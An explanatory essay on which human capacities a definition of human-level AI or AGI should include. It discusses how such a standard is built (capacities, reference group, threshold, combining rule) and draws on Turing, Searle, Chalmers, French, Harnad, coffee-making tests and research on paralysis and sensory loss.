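# Which human capacities count in the definition of human-level AI

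## What does "human-level" require, and why does it need a list?

The plainest definition of human-level AI comes from AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, which describes it as AI that "can reproduce everything a human can do, approximately". A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI with broad rather than narrow ability, and most definitions of it also compare AI with people. Companies now use these terms in public claims. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its model Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. The science writer George Musser responded in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. People can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AI has reached human level,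 because they have different human abilities in mind.

Taken literally, "everything a human can do" includes many things that hardly anyone in AI is trying to build, such as the ability to digest bread, blush, give birth or serve on a jury. Digestion sustains a body, and a computer program has no such body to sustain. Blushing is also bodily, but it tells other people something, so it is harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Roughly half of humanity cannot give birth either, which makes it unclear whether "a human" means a particular person or all people taken together. The law reserves jury service for people, so a machine could not qualify by reasoning better, which is why some expert surveys on AI tell respondents to ignore it.

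AI Impacts explains that a "human-level" machine usually need not look like a person or pass for one. It says a common requirement is that the machine have the economically valuable skills of a human, and that people sometimes narrow the standard further, for example to skill at AI research. These standards describe quite different machines. The definition also depends heavily on how the word "approximately" is read. It could mean doing everything nearly as well as a human does, or doing nearly everything as well as a human does, and a machine could meet either standard without meeting the other.

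A capacity is anything a human can do or undergo, from proving a theorem to digesting food. A cognitive capacity is a capacity to take in, keep, transform or use information, as in reasoning or memory. Sensorimotor capacities are those for sensing the world and moving in it, including touch, balance and control of the hands. Bodily functions are the processes that keep a body alive or allow it to reproduce. Psychologists use "non-cognitive" for traits such as motivation and temperament, not for bodily functions such as digestion.

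### Everything, everything intelligent, or a list of tasks

The obvious fix is to require only the *intelligent* things that humans do. Alan Turing had already separated people's physical capacities from their intellectual ones in 1950, and most later writers have followed. But somebody has to say which capacities are the intelligent ones, and "the ones that make humans intelligent" is a circular answer. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) attributes the problem to the word "intelligence", which AI researchers borrowed from ordinary language, where it never had a settled meaning. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, mentions a paper that collects more than 70 definitions of intelligence from science and engineering. A definition can legitimately avoid this circularity by stipulating which capacities count, such as reasoning, and which don't, such as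 blushing, but that means starting a list.

A list of tasks, such as translating a letter, planning a journey or cooking a dinner, is hard to complete. Cooking a dinner includes shopping, chopping and tasting, and each of these splits further. New tasks also keep appearing. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan points out that young children now learn basic programming and teenagers pass calculus classes, which people a few hundred years ago could not do. A list of human tasks from 1700 would have left both out, though human brains have presumably not changed much since. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" proposal graded systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" but, as Scientific American noted, did not specify which tasks to use or how many.

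*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that replacing the list with "any task" makes the standard either impossible to meet or empty. If the class of tasks has no limits, it includes problems that no algorithm can solve, such as the halting problem, which is to find one procedure that decides, for every possible computer program, whether the program will ever stop. If someone restricts the class so that success becomes possible, "any task" just means competence within whatever domain they chose. The first objection matters little for a *human* standard, since people cannot solve the halting problem either and nobody would ask a human-level machine to do so. The second does apply, because "any task a human can do" is a restricted class, and its meaning depends on which tasks are included.

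The *enumeration problem* is the difficulty of saying which human capacities a standard of human-level performance must include. The term is not an established one, and researchers who work on the problem mostly do so under the heading of defining AGI.

### The four parts of a standard

Any usable standard of human-level performance has four parts, whether or not its author writes them all down:

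- the list of capacities on which to compare the machine with people;
- the reference group, meaning the people in the comparison;
- the threshold, meaning how well the machine must do relative to those people;
- the rule for combining the results into a verdict.

There are two main options for the last part. An all-of rule requires a system to reach the threshold on every listed capacity. An averaging rule adds or averages the scores, so strength in one capacity can make up for weakness in another.

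The same chatbot can pass or fail a test of human-level ability depending on which capacities are on the list, how high the threshold is, which human it is compared with, and how the results are combined. A chatbot without a body might be compared with a shop assistant on three capacities: adding up a column of figures, remembering what a regular customer said last month, and tying a bow on a parcel. The chatbot is much better at sums, slightly worse at remembering the customer, and cannot tie anything. If the list leaves out tying a bow because it concerns hands and not minds, the chatbot falls short only on memory. It would then pass if the threshold were lowered from "as well as" to "nearly as well as", or if a forgetful colleague replaced the shop assistant. With all three capacities on the list, a rule that requires every one fails the chatbot however good its arithmetic becomes. An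 averaging rule might pass it, depending on how much credit the scoring gives for being better than a human at sums.

Majumdar states the combining rules mathematically. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over tasks, which fixes how much each task counts, and let $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ be the score of a system $A$ on a task $\tau$ when it has a budget $B$ of computing power, time and other resources. The averaging version of generality is then

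$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[\Pi(\tau, A; B)],$$

the expected score on a task drawn from $\mu$. A stricter version takes the highest score that the system reaches on at least a share $1-\delta$ of the tasks, weighted by $\mu$. As $\delta$ shrinks towards zero, this comes close to an all-of rule. The notation brings out something that is easy to miss in words: an average needs weights as well as a list. Two people could agree on every item and still reach opposite verdicts because one of them cares more about arithmetic.

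Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and no basis for a theoretical definition, because nobody has specified the reference humans, the tasks, the way to aggregate abilities or the budget. This criticism of the bare phrase seems right, but it is less worrying for anyone who chooses these things and states the choices, as Majumdar also demands of any claim about AGI.

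*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, comes close to doing this. It lists ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, the researchers propose to measure what percentage of a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education a system outperforms. They present the ten results separately in a *cognitive profile* rather than combining them into one score. They discuss two thresholds, the median and the 99th percentile, each of which a system would have to reach on all ten faculties. They require all ten because they think a system with a serious weakness in even one would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

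This design is sensible, but at least about half of the people in the reference group would fail a test that required a median score or better on all ten faculties. About half of any sample scores below the median on any one faculty, and more people would fail as the other nine were added, unless the same people were in the bottom half on every faculty.

The choice of reference group matters as much. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets its standard at the capabilities that well-educated individuals often have. It explicitly rejects the combined knowledge and skill of all such individuals because that standard would be superhuman. It also leaves out motor skill and touch because it aims to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators.

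It is also unclear where to set the threshold for "human-level". AI Impacts imagines machines replacing all hairdressers because their haircuts are slightly worse but very cheap. If "human-level" requires equal quality, every hairdresser could lose their job to a machine that falls short of the standard. If it requires only that customers prefer the machine's product, many existing machines already qualify. AI Impacts also asks whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level. It finds both answers useful, because ability at any price matters for how people will react to such a system and whether it could cause great harm, while ability at a human price matters for the labour market.

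### Where the terms came from

Early forecasts of human-level AI mixed different kinds of capacities. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine feature, described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp, push it against a platform and roll up to knock off a block. It quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. The machine would understand Shakespeare, grease a car and "play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Other researchers thought the timetable optimistic, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply. Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him.

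The list covers literature, manual labour, social manoeuvring, humour and violence. Whoever chose the words didn't explain why these five were included or what else belongs with them. The same article contains a second list, of five faculties that Darrach matched to the robot's main systems: sensation, reason, language, memory and ego. The second list gives no way to tell whether a machine with all five faculties could do a task from the first, such as greasing a car.

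The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared later, on at least two occasions. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. His AGI would rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that otherwise needed a human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such a system need not be conscious, or have any competence "not strictly relevant" to its application. Gubrud therefore chose capacities by their usefulness in factories and war, a criterion that the ability to joke does not obviously meet. Burnell and colleagues quote his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look much broader than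 it was.

The term was coined a second time in 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ). Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled that the phrase lacked "pizazz" but was the best suggestion he got. Neither he nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time.

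The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the word "general" became popular among researchers who felt that AI had narrowed to single tasks, with the chess machine Deep Blue as the leading example. Lists like Minsky's also included physical abilities, but Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI shrank to cognitive tasks when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

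### "General" is a different demand from "human-level"

Burnell and colleagues quote a definition of AGI from Goertzel and Pennachin's book that does not mention humans. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. A system could meet this definition and be worse than a child at most things. Musser gives pocket calculators as an example of systems that are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as an example of systems that were general but barely articulate. Goertzel told him that "the human level is an arbitrary point" on the way to more capable systems.

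A system can also have a long list of skills without being general. MIRI's *What is AGI?* describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs for many separate tasks. It might do well on any list its builders had seen in advance and still be unable to apply what it had learned from one task to an unfamiliar one. Humans are not fully general either. Majumdar points out that they fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and that their competence reflects the environment and culture they have adapted to.

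"Human-like" is a further requirement. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* defines human-like intelligence as thinking by processes comparable to those humans use, and human-level intelligence as thinking as well as humans do by any means. A chess program that searches millions of positions can reach the human level at chess without being human-like.

The name "human-level" is misleading under an all-of rule, which requires a machine to match humans at every skill. A machine passes people early at some skills, arithmetic being the oldest example, and may keep improving at them while it catches up on the rest. By the time it matches humans at the last skill, it is far ahead at many of the others. AI Impacts therefore warns that the first machine to match a human at every mental skill may seem "very super-human". Until then, its profile would be *jagged*, with very high scores on some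 capacities and very low ones on others.

People's abilities are uneven too. MIRI observes that individual people are terrible or mediocre at most tasks and far better than average at only a few, and doubts that any one person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs.

AI Impacts considers a looser standard, "competitive with a human", which would allow a machine to lack some human skills if it had superhuman talents elsewhere. This fits real machines better and is close to how an employer might think, but it is hard to specify what the machine competes on. If the measure is economic value, a microscope is already "super-human" when a company pays more for it than it would pay a person, even though the microscope has no agency or superior cognitive abilities and won't put people out of work. AI Impacts therefore keeps the stricter definition, but warns that predictions about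 human-level AI may start to come true while the machine still falls short on some human skill.

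## Do bodily functions such as digestion count?

The usual argument for excluding digestion goes back to Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing or hearing either, and tries to tell which is the person. The players can brag about their charm or strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Turing thought this drew "a fairly sharp line" between people's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, even if someone invented a material indistinguishable from human skin. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

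The game counts whatever typed conversation can bring out and nothing else, which seems to make a list of capacities unnecessary, but conversation brings out human weaknesses too. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the answerer takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives a total that is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. He also recognises that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason. He calls this objection "a very strong one", but replies that it need not trouble anyone if some machine could play well. Losing the game would therefore not show that a machine can't think, though winning would still count in its favour.

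Turing also listed things that people claimed a machine could never do, such as be kind or beautiful, tell right from wrong, fall in love, learn from experience, use words properly and enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought people mostly reached such conclusions by generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for only one narrow purpose. He wrote that someone could perhaps make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that any attempt to do so would be "idiotic". He thought this disability was important because it contributes to others, such as the difficulty of friendship between a person and a machine.

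That remark makes his distinction between physical and intellectual capacities less clear. Sharing food is one way people become friends, so the ability to taste and digest food affects the ability to make friends, which many people would put on the list. Turing did not say how much of the ability to taste and digest food is necessary for friendship. Not all of it can be, since people who live on tube feeding still have friends.

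### Rules for leaving a function out

The typed game hides the body but gives no reason to ignore any particular part of it. A product rule could supply one, by leaving out functions that produce a substance or a physical change and keeping those that produce information. Searle (1980) considers a version of this rule in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in order to reject it. A replacement rule, suggested here rather than taken from the literature, would leave out a function if a substitute could do the organ's work without changing the person's intelligence, as dialysis does for the kidneys or an artificial heart for the heart. An organisation rule follows from Chalmers (2012), *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which was written in 1993. It leaves out a function if that function would stop once the body's parts were replaced with parts made of different materials, even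 though the new parts affected one another in the same pattern as the old.

The table applies the three rules to six functions.

| Function | Product rule | Replacement rule | Organisation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digestion | Out: it produces nutrients | Out: a drip into a vein can feed a person | Out: metal parts would break down no food |
| Breathing | Out: it exchanges gases | Out: a ventilator can do it | Out: the blood would get no oxygen |
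| Pregnancy | Out: it produces a child | Out: a surrogate can carry the child | Out: no child would grow |
| Immune response | Unclear: it kills invaders but also keeps a record of them | Out: doctors can infuse antibodies | Unclear: the record would survive, the killing would not |
| Sleep | Unclear: it rests the body but also helps memory | No answer: nothing can sleep on a person's behalf | Unclear: any sorting of memories might survive |
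| Blushing | Unclear: it reddens the skin but also tells others something | Out: people who cannot blush still think normally | Unclear: a red lamp could carry the signal, without any blood |

The immune system is a hard case for the product rule. It recognises an invader, keeps a record of it for years and responds faster the next time. If a brain did this, psychologists would call it memory, but nobody counts resistance to measles as intelligence. The rule also excludes work that takes thought, such as planning a carving, because the sculptor's product is a carved stone. One repair, again the author's own, is to count only information that the person can use in deciding what to say or do. This excludes the immune record, since nobody can consult it. It also excludes digestion but keeps the hunger that comes with it, since people act on hunger.

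The replacement rule gets most of the easy cases right because it picks out organs that only keep the brain supplied. A pump, for example, can deliver blood in place of the heart. The nearest thing a computer has to digestion is its power supply, which an intelligence test would not measure. Sleep is harder to classify, because people think worse without it and no device can replace it, though a machine may not need it.

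The rule also has two more serious faults. It is circular, because a doctor must already know which capacities make up intelligence to say that a patient's intelligence has not changed. It may also exclude the brain. If surgeons could replace each neuron with a chip that did exactly the same job, many philosophers would expect the patient to think as before, and the rule would then exclude thinking. The rule fails because a successful replacement shows that a person can do without the original organ, not that its function is irrelevant. Dialysis, for example, replaces the kidneys, but a machine still filters the blood.

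### Simulated thinking and simulated digestion

The organisation rule avoids this fault because it concerns what survives the replacement. Chalmers uses "causal topology" to mean the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what they are made of. A property is an "organizational invariant" if it survives any change that preserves this pattern, such as moving or stretching the system, or replacing small parts with others that do the same local job. Most properties, including flying and digestion, are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground keeps its causal topology but is no longer flying. If metal pieces gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system, it would at some point stop breaking down food and releasing energy. Chalmers argues that most mental properties are organizational invariants, and that a computer with the right organisation would therefore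 have a mind, though it would not digest food.

The philosopher John Searle denies that thinking and digestion differ in this way. He imagines sitting in a room with a rule book in English for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he sends out answers that native speakers cannot tell from their own. Because he still understands none of it, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the whole system, the man together with his rules and papers, understands Chinese. Searle answers that by this reasoning a stomach would understand things too, since at some level of description it also processes information. He also rejects using the product rule to tell the two apart. To the man in the room, the Chinese symbols are squiggles that contain no information, and people outside could just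 as well treat what goes through his gut as information.

Ten years later, Searle (1990) made the comparison more directly in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, pointing out that nobody can run a car on a computer simulation of burning petrol, or digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. He thinks simulated thinking is no more real than simulated digestion. He argues that brains produce mental states through particular chemistry, as when the peptide angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus and causes certain kinds of thirst. He allows that other materials might also produce thought, but they would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and running a program would not provide them.

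Chalmers's reply is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. He accepts that every case of digestion carries out some computation, but argues that this isn't what makes it digestion, because his desktop computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything. He argues that computation is what matters for thinking, because states such as belief, learning and perception are defined by their causes and effects. A system with the same pattern of causes and effects therefore has the same states, as long as it is suitably connected to its surroundings.

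Conscious experience is harder to treat this way, and for it Chalmers uses a thought experiment:

1. Suppose that experience depends on the material, so that a brain and a silicon copy with the same organisation have different experiences.
2. Replace the brain's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences, say of red and of blue.
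3. Take the first of these systems, install the second one's silicon circuit beside the neural circuit it would replace, and add a switch between them.
4. Flipping the switch changes the experience from red to blue and back. But the pattern of causes stays the same, so the person never says, does or thinks anything that registers the change.

Chalmers finds it absurd that someone's experience could switch back and forth between red and blue without their ever being able to notice, so he rejects the first step. The argument depends on treating noticing as something a system *does*, which a person who thinks noticing is itself a biological feeling need not accept. *The causal topography of cognition* (Harnad, 2012) also rejects the conclusion, holding that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it.

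A list based on performance can avoid most of this dispute. The program that Searle discusses in his 1980 paper answered questions about stories, such as whether a man ate the burnt hamburger he was served before he stormed out of the restaurant without paying. A tester can mark "no" as correct without deciding whether the program understood anything. Searle extends his objection to arithmetic, where he thinks the computer "doesn't even get started", but an accountant can still use the computer's total. Similarly, a correct description of a proof is itself a proof. Nobody can live on the output of a simulated stomach, so both sides have a practical reason to leave digestion out. The dispute returns if a list includes understanding, feeling or consciousness, because right answers are only evidence that a system has them.

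### Typed questions that reveal a body

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French doubts that typing hides the body. He describes an island whose only flying animals are seagulls. The island's two philosophers cannot define flight, so they agree to certify something as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail. French thinks the imitation game has the same fault, because it can recognise only the human kind of intelligence.

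French's method relies on "subcognitive" questions, whose answers come from unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. The interrogator first puts the questions to a sample of people from the same culture. She then asks both players and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the average. She might ask how well the name "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star, or how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. No dictionary mentions hiding under leaves, but people who played in them as children know the answer. The same method can reveal anatomy. French imagines someone who is normal except for having eyes on their knees, and who would have unusual associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways.

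French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, includes some questions directly about the body. One asks whether holding cola in the mouth feels more like cold soup, a slap on the backside, cold water on the head or a numb foot waking up. Everyone French asked chose the foot. In another, the players press their palms together, fold down the two middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to move the other fingers apart one pair at a time. The ring fingers will not separate. This quirk of human muscles has nothing to do with thinking, and no engineer would have reason to build it into a robot's hand.

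French thinks that any intelligence needs some network of associations beneath its conscious reasoning, but that the network need not be human. He does not infer that intelligence requires a human body, and he accepts that intelligent people from other cultures, or with disabilities, could fail his version of the test. His argument therefore counts against imitation as a standard of intelligence. If "human-level" means that nobody can tell the machine from a person in conversation, the definition unintentionally includes knees, noses and finger muscles.

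Turing's rules already exclude some of these questions, such as the finger experiment, which is a practical demonstration even if the player only types the result. The questions about smells and names are harder to dismiss because answering them requires only words. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tries to show that a program without a body can answer them. His program counted how often words appeared near each other on about 350 million web pages. To judge "Flugly", it looked for capitalised words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear", and converted the frequencies to a scale from 1 to 10. The film star scored 1, the accountant 2 and the teddy bear 10, the same order French had given. Turney fixed the method in advance and allowed himself one try at each question.

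The result is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. The film star's score rests on a single web page, and the search would also have picked up "Fluffy", a likely name for a toy bear. A reply, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, found that the program failed even on simple questions of this kind because it ignored context and the relations between words. It added that a clever interrogator could still expose a program that answered many of them.

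Language models have since weakened the complaint about context, because they learn from much more text and take the surrounding words into account. They may even know that the ring fingers stay together, since French published the fact. But an interrogator can always invent a question that nobody has written about, and French's case now depends mostly on how often a system without a body would get such questions wrong. Turney agrees with his larger point that the game is too closely tied to humans to be a good test of intelligence in general.

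### From pen-pal to flesh and blood

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, thinks that typed conversation leaves out too much of what people can do. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, describes a series of tests that require more and more resemblance to a person:

- t1, for "toy", covers models of only part of what people can do, such as playing chess.
- T2 is the typed test, extended from one session to a lifetime of correspondence.
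- T3 requires a robot that also deals with people and objects just as a human does.
- T4 requires its internal workings to match a human's as well.
- T5 requires it to match a human in every physical respect, down to the molecules.

Harnad's scheme separates bodily functions by whether other people can observe them in ordinary life. He puts facial expression in T3 and thinks blushing, heart rate and the widening of the pupils arguably belong there too. He puts bleeding, brain waves and being made of flesh in T4. He doesn't discuss digestion. Its chemistry would seem to fall under T4, but friends would eventually notice someone who never ate, so a robot that had to pass T3 for a lifetime might at least have to appear to eat.

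Harnad thinks T3 is the right level. T2 is too low because a pen-pal could enclose a blue object with a letter and ask about it, and a computer without sensors couldn't answer. He also argues that words get their meaning from interacting with the things they refer to, so even a computer that could keep up a lifelong correspondence probably needs some of a robot's abilities. T4 is too high because nobody knows which biological details are essential to having a mind, and people don't scan each other's brains before treating each other as thinking beings.

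To test this intuition, Harnad imagines nine close friends of 40 years who turn out to be man-made. All nine pass T3, six of them also pass T4, and three of those pass T5. They all cry when hurt, though three do not bleed and three bleed the wrong kind of blood. Harnad expects us to agree that none of them could safely lose their civil rights. The example is good support for leaving blood off the list but weaker support for including blushing, because a tenth friend who never blushed would surely keep their rights as well.

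French thinks harder tests are pointless when the typed one is already too hard. He compares Harnad to a committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock, and then answers its critics by raising the weight to 25 tonnes. Harnad reports a different objection from Larry Hauser, who asks how passing T3 can be evidence of intelligence when passing T2 is not, if a machine needs a robot's abilities to pass T2. Harnad replies that this need is a hypothesis and could be false. If a pure program did pass T2, he argues, Searle's Chinese room would show that it had no mind.

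Searle doesn't think a robot body would give a program understanding. He imagines himself inside the robot, receiving some symbols from a camera and sending out some that move its limbs, and argues that he would still understand nothing. Harnad answers that a man can carry out every step of a program but cannot *be* a camera or an arm, so the thought experiment no longer covers the whole system. They disagree about what it takes to have a mind. Someone who only wants to compare a machine's abilities with a person's can leave that question open, score the machine's use of sensors and limbs, and ignore blushing.

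### Self-regulation and bodily feeling

Another argument for including the body is that intelligence may depend on looking after one. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 that AI researchers define intelligence as achieving goals without asking whose goals they are. Living things have their own goals because they must keep temperature, energy and much else within the range that allows survival (homeostasis). They sense how well they are doing this through feelings such as hunger and pain. Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials, so that the robots would have to protect themselves. They suggested that such robots might develop something like feelings and cope better with unfamiliar surroundings.

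This was a proposal for machines that nobody had yet built, and much of the evidence for it comes from Damasio's earlier work on people. Some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes score normally on intelligence tests but make ruinous decisions about money and work. They also show weaker bodily reactions, such as sweating, before they take a risk. These cases suggest that bodily feeling helps people make decisions. The patients would count as unimpaired if the list of human capacities included only reasoning and vocabulary, but not if it also included practical judgement.

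The neuroscientist Anil Seth also connects the mind with the regulation of a living body, but his claim is about consciousness, which he treats as separate from intelligence. He thinks experience probably depends on being alive. His argument is a reason to doubt that a capable machine feels anything, but it doesn't make metabolism one of the abilities that human-level AI needs.

Turing had already answered a version of the demand for feeling. Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor, had said in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing proposed questioning the machine about its sonnet, for example by asking why it wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The machine might reply that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. If it kept giving answers that good, Turing thought, Jefferson would have to accept them or else doubt that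 anyone but himself had feelings.

Humans may use bodily feeling to set priorities only because they evolved with bodies. Chess programs pursue a goal without having to keep anything alive, although people chose the goal for them. A list of required capacities can therefore include the abilities that feeling supports in humans, such as weighing risks, noticing damage and dropping a plan that is going badly, regardless of how a machine achieves them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a machine can do these things well without a body to look after.

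## Do movement, touch and the other senses count?

Movement and the senses are harder to leave off the list than digestion, because they depend so heavily on the brain. Someone carrying a full cup across a room needs muscles, but must also judge the cup's weight, feel it start to slip and adjust their arm before the liquid spills. "Physical ability" covers three things: the strength and quality of the body, including its eyes, ears and skin; control of that body; and knowledge of how physical things behave, such as that a full cup spills when tilted.

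### Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen

A test often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires movement, touch and other senses. Wozniak only made a prediction. According to MIRI, he said in 2007 that no robot would ever go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives rules for a test based on this. The robot starts at the front door of a householder with no special knowledge of AI. It must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, find the coffee and equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. By the proposal's estimate, a 10-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice.

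The robot's body needs a hand that can grip both a jar and a spoon, motors strong enough to lift a kettle and a camera sharp enough to read a label. It needs enough control to open the jar without crushing it and to pour water into the cup without spilling. It also needs to know where people tend to keep coffee, what the buttons on a machine probably do and that a kettle must be open before water goes in. A robot that fails the test may lack any of these, or it may fail to persuade someone to let it into the house.

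One way to separate these capacities is to have a person supply some of them. In *can claude teach me to make coffee*, philh walked around a London flat, taking photographs and following instructions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Because a person did the physical work, the mistakes came mostly from the model's vision and planning. It mistook cocoa powder for instant coffee, though the real coffee was in the next jar. It settled for a saucepan because it had not seen the kettle and never asked for photographs of the rest of the kitchen. The experiment ended with a cup of coffee, but only because philh overlooked several errors. Readers who repeated it with newer models had mixed results. GPT-5.5 from OpenAI needed six minutes and made one slip, while two Claude models failed badly. These were single informal trials in different kitchens, but they suggest that a system with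 no body can have much of the knowledge that the test requires.

The opposite arrangement puts a person in control of a robot's body. New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* describes Isaac 0, a home robot that folds T-shirts by itself but needs help with trousers and pillowcases. A remote operator looks through its cameras and takes over its arms for five to ten seconds at a time. If the operator can fold a pillowcase this way, the robot's arms are good enough for the job, but it lacks the control to do it alone.

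### The argument from paralysis

*A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skill on the grounds that tests of it partly measure motors and sensors. A better gripper raises a robot's score even if its program stays the same. A physicist who could not move would fail the coffee test, but nobody would think the physicist unintelligent.

Research on paralysis supports this. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem leaves people awake but able to move little except their eyes. Caroline Schnakers and colleagues tested ten such patients in 2008, using questions they could answer with eye movements. Patients with damage only in the brainstem had largely normal cognitive abilities, and injuries elsewhere in the brain probably explained the other patients' problems. This shows only that people can keep their ability to reason after losing most movement, since these patients had moved normally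 for years before they became ill.

Children with spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence on whether people can *develop* that ability without much movement. The disease weakens their muscles early in life, and many never walk. In 2002, Arpad von Gontard and colleagues reported that 96 children and adolescents with the disease had an average IQ of about 110 on a test of visual puzzles, compared with 107 for their healthy siblings and 104 for unrelated children. Some later studies of the most severe form have found lower scores, but many children with that form depend on ventilators and cannot speak, which makes them hard to test and may hold back their learning in other ways.

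Lacking a sense also leaves most reasoning intact. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2019 that people blind from birth distinguish words such as "sparkle" and "glow" much as sighted people do. Her laboratory also found that blind people agree less than sighted people about the colours of particular objects, but reason about colour in similar ways. Deaf children who grow up without a language they can perceive tend to fall behind in understanding what other people believe. Deaf children who learn sign language from deaf parents do about as well as hearing children, so the delay seems to come from missing language rather than deafness itself.

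Touch matters more for movement than for reasoning. Ian Waterman, an Englishman, lost all sense of touch and of the position of his limbs below the neck after an infection at the age of 19. He could still think as well as before, and his muscles still worked, but he had lost the information that people normally use to control their bodies. At first he could not even sit up. He learned to move again by watching his limbs and planning each movement, and he would fall if the lights went out.

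These cases show that people can be intelligent without normal movement, sight, hearing or touch, but that isn't enough reason to leave those capacities out of a human-level standard. The same argument would also exclude memory and language. Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, but still scored above average on intelligence tests. Some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logical puzzles. Hardly anyone would exclude memory or language because of such cases. A human-level standard compares AI with what people can generally do, including things a person can lack without being any less intelligent.

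### Movement as work for the brain

One argument for including control of movement is that it consists of processing information. To pick up a cup, the brain must work out where the hand is, predict what each command to the muscles will do, and correct errors within a fraction of a second. If processing information makes a capacity cognitive, then controlling a hand is cognitive.

Supporters of this view can point to the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues counted the cells in four human brains in 2009 and found an average of 86 billion neurons, about 69 billion of them (80%) in the cerebellum. This percentage doesn't measure how much of the brain's work is movement, because most neurons in the cerebellum are very small and it also contributes to language and planning. People can even manage without it to some extent. Doctors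 in China reported in 2014 that a 24-year-old woman had no cerebellum. She had not walked until she was seven and was still unsteady, but she was married and had a child.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave another reason in 1988. He observed that computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox. Scientific American gives folding laundry and turning doorknobs as examples of tasks that are hard for machines. Moravec argued that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years improving perception and movement, so people do them without noticing the difficulty, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and still takes effort.

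A shortage of data may also explain the paradox. Language models can learn from the vast amount of writing on the internet, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands do. In Jacobs's *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics calls this missing resource a "robotics internet". The company collects data from people who do chores in gloves fitted with sensors. If data is the main obstacle, the gap should shrink as companies collect more of it, and physical skill may not be the last human ability that machines match.

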